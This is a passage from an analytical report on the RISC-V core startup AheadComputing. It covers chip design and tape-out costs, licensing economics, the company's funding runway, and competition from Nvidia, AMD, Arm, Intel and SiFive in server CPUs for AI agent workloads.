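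Next, engineers write the core's logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Licensees mainly buy this code. SiFive uses a newer language, Chisel, which helps a fairly small team update many cores. *Ventana RISC-V CPUs Beating Next Generation Intel Sapphire Rapids!* (Patel, 2022) reported that many experienced CPU architects dislike Chisel because they find its code harder to debug and its circuits harder to get running fast enough.

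Verification checks that the logic does what the instruction set requires. Engineers run huge numbers of random instruction sequences through a simulation of the logic and compare the results with those of a simpler reference program. Out-of-order cores are especially hard to check because a fault may appear only when a mispredicted branch, a cache miss and an interrupt coincide.

For longer tests, engineers load the logic onto an emulator or an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture. Akeana, another RISC-V core designer, ran Linux on emulators before it taped out its Alpine test chip. The GPU startup Bolt Graphics spent four years on FPGA testing and customer evaluation before its first test chip, according to KitGuru's *Bolt Graphics tapes out Zeus GPU test chip on TSMC 12nm FFC*. Emulators and FPGAs run much more slowly than a finished chip, so engineers can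 use them to check the logic but not to measure the clock speed the chip will reach.

The clock speed depends heavily on physical design, in which engineers turn the logic into a layout of transistors and wires for a particular manufacturing process. At 4 GHz, a signal has 250 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to get through a pipeline stage. If the slowest path takes 275 picoseconds, the core can run at only 3.6 GHz, about 9% below the target. The designers can rework that path or split the stage in two, but with a longer pipeline the core loses more time on each misprediction.

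The company then sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Engineers can't measure speed and power directly until the chips come back, which usually takes several months. If the chips have a serious fault, the company may have to pay for a second version and wait again.

Patel estimated in 2022 that an I/O die, the part of a processor that connects it to memory and other devices, cost about $20 million to design and tape out on TSMC's 16 nm process and $30 million on its 7 nm process. A small test chip should cost much less, particularly if it uses an older process or shares wafers with other companies' designs. Bolt used TSMC's 12 nm process for its test chip, which customers will benchmark before production planned for late 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bolt Graphics tapes out its first Zeus GPU test chip*. But a CPU core runs at a lower clock speed on an old process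 than it could on a new one, so its maker still has to estimate the speed on the new process, which matters most to server buyers.

Turning a test chip into a product can take years. NextSilicon previewed its Arbel RISC-V core in October 2025 and expects 64-core and 128-core processors to be available in early 2028, according to StorageNewsletter's *NextSilicon to Productize Arbel RISC-V Core Into 64-Core Enterprise Processor* (2026). That is a gap of more than two years, even though NextSilicon is designing both the core and the processor around it.

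### The licensee's chip

A licensee normally gets the logic, tests and documentation, often with help from the licensor's engineers. Its own team has to connect the cores to memory and other hardware, then verify and lay out the whole chip. Projects often fall behind schedule at this stage. Sacra's *SiFive services act as royalty insurance* attributes delayed tape-outs to the risks of integration rather than the price of the core. For example, a core that worked on its designer's test chip might stop responding in a customer's chip because that chip delivers data in a different order.

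Patel put the cost of a custom server chip in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A customer spending that much will probably care more about proof that the core works than about a modest discount on it. Small customers have cheaper ways to experiment. Under one Arm programme, some startups pay no annual fee and owe a licence payment only if they manufacture the design, according to Sacra's *Arm Flexible Access Undercuts SiFive*. A new RISC-V company will find it hard to charge such customers much upfront.

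Sacra's *Large Customer Pullback Threatens SiFive* points out that a licensor can also lose years of fees, service work and royalties when one large customer drops a chip or starts designing its own cores. It gives Intel's abandoned RISC-V project as an example.

Royalties follow if the chip reaches production. Arm expects its recent agreements to raise royalties over the next 12 to 24 months, according to AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*, but Arm is an established supplier whose cores are already in billions of devices. If AheadComputing delivered a finished core in early 2027 and its first customer needed two years to bring out a chip, the first royalties would arrive in 2029.

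### Where AheadComputing stands

SiliconANGLE reported in January 2026 that AheadComputing planned its first tape-out through TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. The company did not give a release date or say which TSMC process it would use. The new money was partly meant to pay for the test chip, so the company had presumably not yet finished physical design.

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to have been no public news of a tape-out, a named customer, another funding round or a founder's departure. No one had published measurements of a working chip either. In July the company was still advertising for an architect to propose and prototype features, although that work could have been for a second core. Startups often keep quiet about a tape-out until they know the chip works, so the lack of news is only weak evidence of a delay.

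Besides core designs and chiplets, the company plans to sell compute subsystems, according to Eclipse. A subsystem is a ready-made group of cores, typically with the shared cache and connections they need. Buying one saves the customer some integration work. Arm followed a similar path, from cores to subsystems to its own finished processor. Other companies can turn a subsystem into a chiplet, as Alphawave Semi did with one of Arm's, according to Semiconductor Digest.

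With a chiplet, the customer gets a manufactured die and does not have to lay out the CPU cores. Patel thought this could cut the cost of a custom processor from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of millions. But the seller has to pay for a production design, order wafers before it knows how many chiplets it will sell, and replace faulty parts. AheadComputing could avoid most of those expenses as long as it sells only designs.

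Eclipse also expects the company to begin with workstations and edge computing (machines near where people use the data), then move to cloud and mobile. This order is surprising for a company that raised money by citing the needs of AI data centres. A workstation chip may be an easier first product because it needs fewer cores and its user notices a fast core. But moving to RISC-V is harder for workstation buyers, who depend on commercial programs they cannot recompile.

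### The four partners

AheadComputing credits Alchip, Cadence, SkyeChip and Tenstorrent with helping make its first product possible, but does not say what each one does. Their other work suggests likely roles.

Alchip designs custom chips for AI and high-performance computing. In 2025 it reported results from a stacked-die test chip that included a CPU core and circuits for linking chiplets, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Alchip’s 3DIC Validation Paves Way for 2nm–3nm Stacked Architectures* (2025). Alchip could do AheadComputing's physical design and manage the tape-out with TSMC. Such design firms typically charge a one-off engineering fee. A listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, describes these fees for another firm's work from specification to tape-out.

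Cadence is one of the main suppliers of the software engineers use to simulate, verify and lay out chips. It also sells ready-made circuits, and supplied on-chip memory for a chip the startup Signaloid is making at TSMC. Fast memory blocks would be useful to AheadComputing because a large core contains many caches and buffers.

The Malaysian company SkyeChip licenses memory interfaces and the connections between parts of a chip. AheadComputing will need both of these to turn a core into a complete test chip or subsystem. SkyeChip might also become a customer. It set aside 82 million ringgit from its 2026 share offering (about $20 million at four ringgit to the dollar) to develop CPU and AI chips with an Arm subsystem. It may use RISC-V instead if it doesn't get an agreement for that subsystem, according to The Star's *SkyeChip listing set to spur industry* (2026).

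XPU.pub reports that Tenstorrent already has a fast RISC-V core, Ascalon X, and has put eight of them on a 12 nm development chip made by TSMC. Tenstorrent can offer experience with the steps AheadComputing is going through, and could license AheadComputing's core for its own processors. But it is also working on a faster core of its own for 2027, so it may compete with AheadComputing.

A chip designer would normally pay Alchip, Cadence and SkyeChip. Their involvement shows that AheadComputing is preparing to build something, but it is little evidence of demand for the product. AheadComputing also mentioned "customer design exploration" with hyperscalers, which sounds like talks or trials rather than signed licences.

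### How long the money might last

AheadComputing has not published its spending, but its staff numbers allow a rough estimate. The company had 40 staff in February 2025. Slashdot's *Top Researchers Leave Intel To Build Startup With 'The Biggest, Baddest CPU'* reported 80 by the middle of the year, and the number had reached nearly 120 by January 2026. If hiring was steady between those dates, the staff had done about 90 person-years of work by the time of the second round.

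If each person cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and payroll taxes, that work cost $22.5 million, nearly all of the roughly $23 million the company had raised before January. At $200,000 per person, the company would have had about $5 million left before paying for software and offices.

The same assumptions give a range for how long the new $30 million would last with 120 employees. The last column sets aside $5 million for design software and a test chip, which is a guess:

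| Yearly cost per employee | Yearly payroll | $30 million lasts | With $5 million set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $24 million | 15 months | 12 to 13 months |
| $250,000 | $30 million | 12 months | 10 months |
| $300,000 | $36 million | 10 months | 8 months |

On the middle assumption, with the $5 million set aside, the money would have run out in late November 2026. There is no sign that the company has closed, so it may be spending less, earning something from customers or raising money without announcing it. The round still looks like enough for about a year of work and perhaps a test chip, but it is very unlikely to last until the company earns royalties.

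Licence sales would have to grow quickly to fill the gap. A $30 million payroll is almost four fifths of SiFive's revenue in 2023, when SiFive had over 100 paying customers. In March 2026, SkyeChip had 18 projects under way worth 247.1 million ringgit in total, according to Maybank's *SkyeChip Berhad (“SkyeChip”) IPO is now open!* (2026). That averages about $3.4 million each at the same exchange rate, so AheadComputing would need to earn the value of nearly nine such projects every year to cover its payroll.

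Even a successful chip might not bring in enough royalties. If a customer made 200,000 processors a year, valued at $2,000 each, and paid a 2% royalty (all three numbers are invented), AheadComputing would get $8 million a year.

The company will therefore almost certainly need a larger round, and 2026 was a good year to look for one. SiFive raised $400 million in April at a valuation of $3.65 billion (SiFive, 2026). Nuvacore, a new CPU startup, was finishing its seed round that month and expected to start raising a Series A within a few months, according to Bloomberg's *Sequoia-Backed Chip Startup Looks to Overhaul CPUs for AI Era* (2026).

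### What Ventana, Rivos and OXMIQ raised

AheadComputing has raised $53 million, close to the $60 million raised by OXMIQ, which is developing a GPU core to license. OXMIQ has its core running on an FPGA and says licensing avoids the cost of developing full chips. Fundomo invested in AheadComputing's 2025 round and co-led OXMIQ's latest round, and Jim Keller sits on both companies' boards.

Companies that set out to make chips have needed more money. Ventana, which designed RISC-V server cores and planned to sell them as chiplets, had raised $108 million by December 2022. Patel called it perhaps the most impressive of 13 RISC-V companies. Ventana planned to fit 16 cores on its first chiplet in 62 square millimetres, less than the area of AMD's eight-core equivalent. It expected processors with up to 128 cores to perform about as well as AMD's best server chips of the time.

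Those performance figures came from simulations. Ventana planned to tape out in early 2023 and ship in volume by the end of that year. Its first core lacked RISC-V's vector instructions because the standard was ratified too late for the design, so operating systems that require the RVA23 profile would not support it. Qualcomm bought Ventana in December 2025.

Rivos, another RISC-V startup, raised more than $250 million in a single round in 2024 to get its first AI server chip manufactured. Meta, which was developing its own AI chips, later bought the company.

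A similar acquisition could reward AheadComputing's investors even if the company never earned a royalty. It would be less welcome to a customer halfway through designing a chip, because the buyer might keep future cores for itself and move the engineers to its own projects. Before committing to the core, a large customer would probably want the right to keep using and modifying the design if AheadComputing were sold.

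## The market for AI CPUs and the rival processors

AheadComputing was right that demand for data-centre CPUs would grow. In the third quarter of 2026, Intel could not make enough server processors to fill its orders, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told analysts he was "disappointed" (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*). But the new business has gone to companies that already had chips to sell.

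### Sales and supply

Intel's data-centre division took in $7.3 billion in the quarter, 78% more than a year earlier. That was its strongest growth in 15 years, according to Blackwood (2026) in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*. AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion. That total includes GPUs, but AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027.

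Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, attributes much of the demand to agents and calls them "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". The model behind an agent still runs mostly on GPUs, while the agent's tools and sandboxes need CPUs. *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026) is therefore misleading when it explains the demand by saying that agents run more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs. Cloud companies also use these processors for websites and databases, so the sales totals do not show how many went to agents.

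The number of processors sold grew much more slowly than revenue. Shipments of x86 server CPUs rose 20% over the year, according to Mercury Research figures in Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*. If revenue from them rose by about 80%, the average processor brought in 1.5 times as much as a year earlier. This estimate is rough because Intel's data-centre division also sells other products. Higher prices or a move to chips with more cores could explain the difference. To the extent that buyers moved to chips with more cores, they were spending on extra cores rather than waiting for faster ones.

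Tan gave three reasons for Intel's shortage. The company is still working on the yield (the share of chips that work) and production time of its Intel 3 manufacturing process. The whole industry is short of the substrates that connect the dies in its newest processors. And an explosion in October killed two workers at an Intel factory in Israel and shut the factory down, which will reduce shipments of some server CPUs in the fourth quarter.

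A new core design would not solve any of these problems. AheadComputing's customers would also need wafers and packaging, and would compete for them with AMD, which says it has secured supplies for much higher volumes. The shortage is also uneven. An executive at a company that builds Intel systems told Martin that its business customers were still getting processors, probably because Dell and Supermicro had reserved enough for them. The executive said that hyperscalers buy every processor Intel has and ask for more.

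Arm-based processors have become the main alternative to x86. Arm says its share of servers at the largest cloud companies rose from 15% in 2024 to more than 50% in 2025, and it expects more than 60% by the end of 2026 (*Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026). These figures probably count only new servers, since cloud companies keep their machines for years and Arm's share of all servers could hardly rise that fast.

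Hsiao (2026) points out in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* that Arm's revenue grew mainly because of new licensing deals, although its data-centre royalties doubled over the year to the September quarter. Licensing revenue rose 50% from a year earlier, while overall royalties rose only 8%. So companies are willing to pay for core designs, which is good for AheadComputing's business model. But some of the server chips due around 2029 are probably already committed to Arm.

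Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, nearly seven times Intel's and AMD's combined. Most of that did not come from CPUs, but Ehsan (2026), in *$20 Billion*, reported in June that Nvidia expected $20 billion in CPU revenue. If that is for a single year, it is about two thirds of the annual revenue of Intel's data-centre division at its current rate.

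AheadComputing cited a McKinsey forecast of AI's share of all computing when it announced its round. If companies keep dividing their AI budgets as they do now, most of the predicted growth will be in GPUs, which is a reason to be careful with the forecast.

### The ratio of CPUs to GPUs

Another common argument for CPUs is that agents need one CPU for every GPU, whereas older AI data centres had one for every four. Bajarin (2026) made this argument in detail in March, in *Secret Agent CPU*. Bajarin describes a "resource relationship" between CPUs and GPUs, which could mean chips, cores or whole servers, but warns that spending and power will not become equal.

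The ratio of CPUs to GPUs depends heavily on whether it is measured in chips, cores or dollars. Suppose an AI system has one 64-core CPU for every four GPUs, or 16 cores per GPU. If its replacement has one 256-core CPU for every GPU, the ratio rises fourfold in chips and sixteenfold in cores. The change in dollars could still be small. Bajarin estimates that a rack of CPUs costs about $300,000 and a rack of GPUs more than $4 million, so with equal numbers of racks, CPUs would account for about 7% of the combined cost.

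Bajarin's estimates come from a model of a one-gigawatt data centre. When racks of CPUs for agents get 5% of the power, the data centre produces about 2% more tokens, and each token costs 3.7% less. If that power comes from the GPUs' share, 5% fewer GPUs have to produce 2% more tokens, so each must do about 7% more work. Bajarin thinks this is possible because GPUs sit idle for 12 to 22% of inference time while agents do other things. The benefit runs out when CPUs take roughly 10% of the power.

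A GPU rack draws about seven times as much power as a CPU rack, so 5% of the power is enough to run about one CPU rack for every 2.7 GPU racks. The GPU racks also contain some CPUs.

The estimate of idle time is also open to doubt, because a GPU can serve other agents while one waits for a tool. Bajarin's list of times when "the CPU does the work" includes waiting for a person's approval, when the CPU is nearly idle too.

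The executive who spoke to Martin said enterprise customers were not yet building data centres for the kind of agents that need equal numbers of CPUs and GPUs, but expected them to need more CPUs as they ran more models themselves. Even if the ratio of CPUs to GPUs rises as far as Bajarin predicts, buyers could meet the need just as well with more cores as with faster ones.

### Processors from Nvidia, AMD, Arm and Intel

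Three of the newest server processors differ greatly in how many cores they have:

| | Cores per chip | Threads per core | Chips per rack | Cores per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 2 | 192 | 16,896 |
| AMD Venice | 256 | 2 | 144 | 36,864 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 1 | about 330 | over 45,000 |

(The core counts for Venice follow from AMD's figure of nearly 74,000 threads in a rack, at two threads per core. The number of Arm chips follows from Bajarin's figure for the cores in a liquid-cooled rack.)

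Nvidia's Vera has the fewest cores, and Nvidia emphasizes the performance of each one. The company says Vera has memory bandwidth of up to 1.2 terabytes a second, or nearly 14 gigabytes a second per core when all 88 are busy. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro are due to sell racks with Vera CPUs and no GPUs, so Vera also competes for customers who want only CPUs.

Venice is the sixth generation of EPYC, AMD's line of server processors. AMD began shipping it in the third quarter, and cloud companies plan to start renting out machines that use it in early 2027. Su said early demand was the strongest for any new EPYC generation. AMD's all-CPU rack, Helion, is aimed at buyers who want as many threads as possible.

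Arm launched the AGI CPU, its own finished processor, in March 2026. Each chip uses 300 watts, so the processors in a full rack draw about 100 kilowatts. Arm expects the first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027, and up to $2 billion in revenue from the chip by March 2028. Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt are also Arm-based, but each company builds its chip for its own cloud, where customers rent it by the hour.

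Intel sells the Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+, and plans to follow them with Diamond Rapids, which Oracle intends to use in its cloud.

Independent tests of single-thread speed have covered older chips, such as Amazon's Graviton4 and Intel's Xeon 8480+, which tied in benchmarks by Lin and colleagues. The Graviton4 uses cores licensed from Arm, so the tie shows that a licensed core can match one Intel designed for its own use.

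AMD has already won the kind of order that would suit AheadComputing best. According to Kovar, OpenAI chose AMD's Turin, the x86 generation before Venice, as the CPU to work alongside its first custom AI chips, which do not tie it to CUDA.

### Nvidia's argument for fast cores

Nvidia sells Vera with much the same argument that AheadComputing uses to raise money. In a technical article about the chip, Nvidia describes records of 163,594 agent sessions, over 97% of which followed a unique course. The sessions typically consisted of a long series of dependent steps, with short bursts in which several tools or sub-agents ran at once. In one 33-minute Claude Code session, the main agent spent most of the time working through its steps in order. Nvidia concludes that buyers should judge a processor by how fast it gets through the series, not by its number of cores.

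Nvidia attributes Vera's speed to a wide front end, good branch prediction, deep out-of-order execution and fast memory. AheadComputing's job advertisements mention most of the same features.

A faster core may shorten a coding agent's run by only a few percent, because the agent's sequence of steps also includes waiting for the model's replies. This weakens the argument for both companies.

Nvidia's main performance claim is that Vera delivers up to 1.5 times Venice's per-core performance on work such as compiling, checking code and running Python. Nvidia measured Vera in its own laboratory in July 2026, but it estimated Venice's results on individual programs from an overall benchmark score for Venice and its own tests of Turin. If Venice's gains over Turin are larger for compilers than for other programs, the estimate would understate Venice's compiling speed.

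The benchmark, SPECrate, also runs many copies of a program at once and measures their combined output. Dividing that output by the number of cores gives the average work per core when the chip is fully loaded. This figure does not measure how quickly a single thread would finish on an otherwise idle machine, where a core can usually run at a higher frequency.

Even if Nvidia's figure is accurate, AMD is still ahead on total output. If each Vera core is 1.5 times as fast as a Venice core, Vera's 88 cores do the work of 132 Venice cores. The largest Venice has 256, so it would do nearly twice as much work as one Vera. The gap between racks is smaller, with Nvidia's 16,896 cores equal to about 25,300 of AMD's, and AMD's rack has 36,864. An operator running thousands of sandboxes would probably choose Venice, unless the difference in price or power were very large.

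Nvidia counters that a chip with many cores can speed up a single thread only by leaving other cores idle, which wastes the memory bought for them. It assumes 8 GB per core, so idling half the cores of a 256-core chip would leave about a terabyte unused, which is expensive when memory is scarce. But sandboxes waiting for a model still occupy memory while using almost no CPU time, so some of that terabyte could hold them.

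Nvidia's campaign is useful publicity for AheadComputing but also a serious problem. Buyers will hear the case for faster cores from a company they already deal with. Buyers who agree can order Vera, which runs existing Arm software, years before they could get a chip with AheadComputing's core.

### Cores that other companies can license

AheadComputing competes directly with other suppliers of core designs, of which Arm is by far the largest. Arm's Neoverse server cores have two advantages that a new design cannot have at first. Customers can test chips that use them, and cloud companies have already moved software to Arm.

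Arm's decision to sell the AGI CPU may help its smaller rivals. A company that licenses an Arm core for a server chip now competes with its supplier and may want a second source of designs. AheadComputing could offer one, though it plans to move from designs to chiplets, which would eventually put it in a position similar to Arm's.

SiFive is the closest comparison because it also licenses RISC-V cores. Byrne reported in *P870 Raises RISC-V Performance Bar* that SiFive claims its P870 does 40% more work per cycle than the earlier P670. That made the P870 the first licensable RISC-V core to outpace the mainstream Arm core of its day, the Cortex-A720. SiFive aimed the P870 at networking, storage, consumer and car chips, whose buyers do not expect to install ready-made software. Byrne also wrote that SiFive had a "credibility problem" because it had announced a new core every year or so but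 could not point to a major customer that was increasing production.

SiFive expected the basic P870 core to be ready by mid-2024 and its customers to have sample chips about a year later. In August 2026, about two years after the core was due, the company showed BigSky, a development server with 32 cores of a version called the P870-D. According to *SiFive Drives RISC-V Into The Data Center With BigSky Server Platform* (Lilly, 2026), the server has 256 GB of memory and room for GPUs, supports Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, and meets the RVA23 profile. Engineers can use it to port software and to try out a chip design before they pay for production.

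BigSky's cores run at 2 GHz, about half the top speed of a current Intel server chip. To match the Intel chips on a single thread, they would need roughly twice the instructions per cycle (IPC), and a 40% gain over the P670 is probably not enough. AheadComputing can reasonably hope to do better than the P870, which SiFive did not design with agents in mind, but SiFive has $400 million in new funding to spend on a successor.

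Tenstorrent, with its Ascalon core, is a more awkward rival because it is also AheadComputing's partner. If its next core arrives in 2027 as planned, both companies could be offering high-performance RISC-V designs to the same few cloud companies. Jim Keller, who runs Tenstorrent and sits on AheadComputing's board, would then have duties to both.

### How fast a new core would have to be

Lin and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate what a RISC-V core needs to compete on a single thread. Their Xeon 8480+ averaged 2.40 instructions per cycle on integer programs and reaches 3.8 GHz, and the RISC-V versions of the programs needed 8% more instructions. By the Iron Law, a RISC-V core would need these averages on the same programs:

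| Frequency | IPC to match the Xeon | IPC to be 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GHz | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 3 GHz | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 4 GHz | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Graviton4 averaged 3.32 in the same tests, at up to 2.8 GHz. A core that averaged 3.7 at 4 GHz would be remarkable but not absurd. At 3 GHz, it would need to average 4.9, which looks much harder. The Xeon 8480+ is an older chip, so the real target is higher.

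Speed alone would not be enough to win customers, because a buyer can purchase a Vera or a Venice one at a time but has to pay for a whole chip project to use a licensed core. If the project cost $300 million, in line with Patel's estimate of hundreds of millions, and the customer made 200,000 processors, development would add $1,500 to the cost of each. With a million processors, it would add $300. Only the largest cloud companies buy on that scale, and several already have their own Arm chips. To switch, they would need a gain large enough to cover the cost of the project and the move to RISC-V, and some assurance that AheadComputing would be around to design the next core.

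They would also have to compare the new core with the processors of 2029, not 2026. Suppose AheadComputing designs a core 1.5 times as fast as the best rival in 2026, and a customer's chip reaches the market three years later. If rival cores improve by 5% a year, the lead shrinks to 1.30 times. At 10% a year it shrinks to 1.13 times, and at 15% it is gone. AheadComputing can allow for this by aiming higher from the start, but it has to guess how fast its rivals will improve. Nvidia, AMD, Arm and Intel can also all afford to work on several generations at once.
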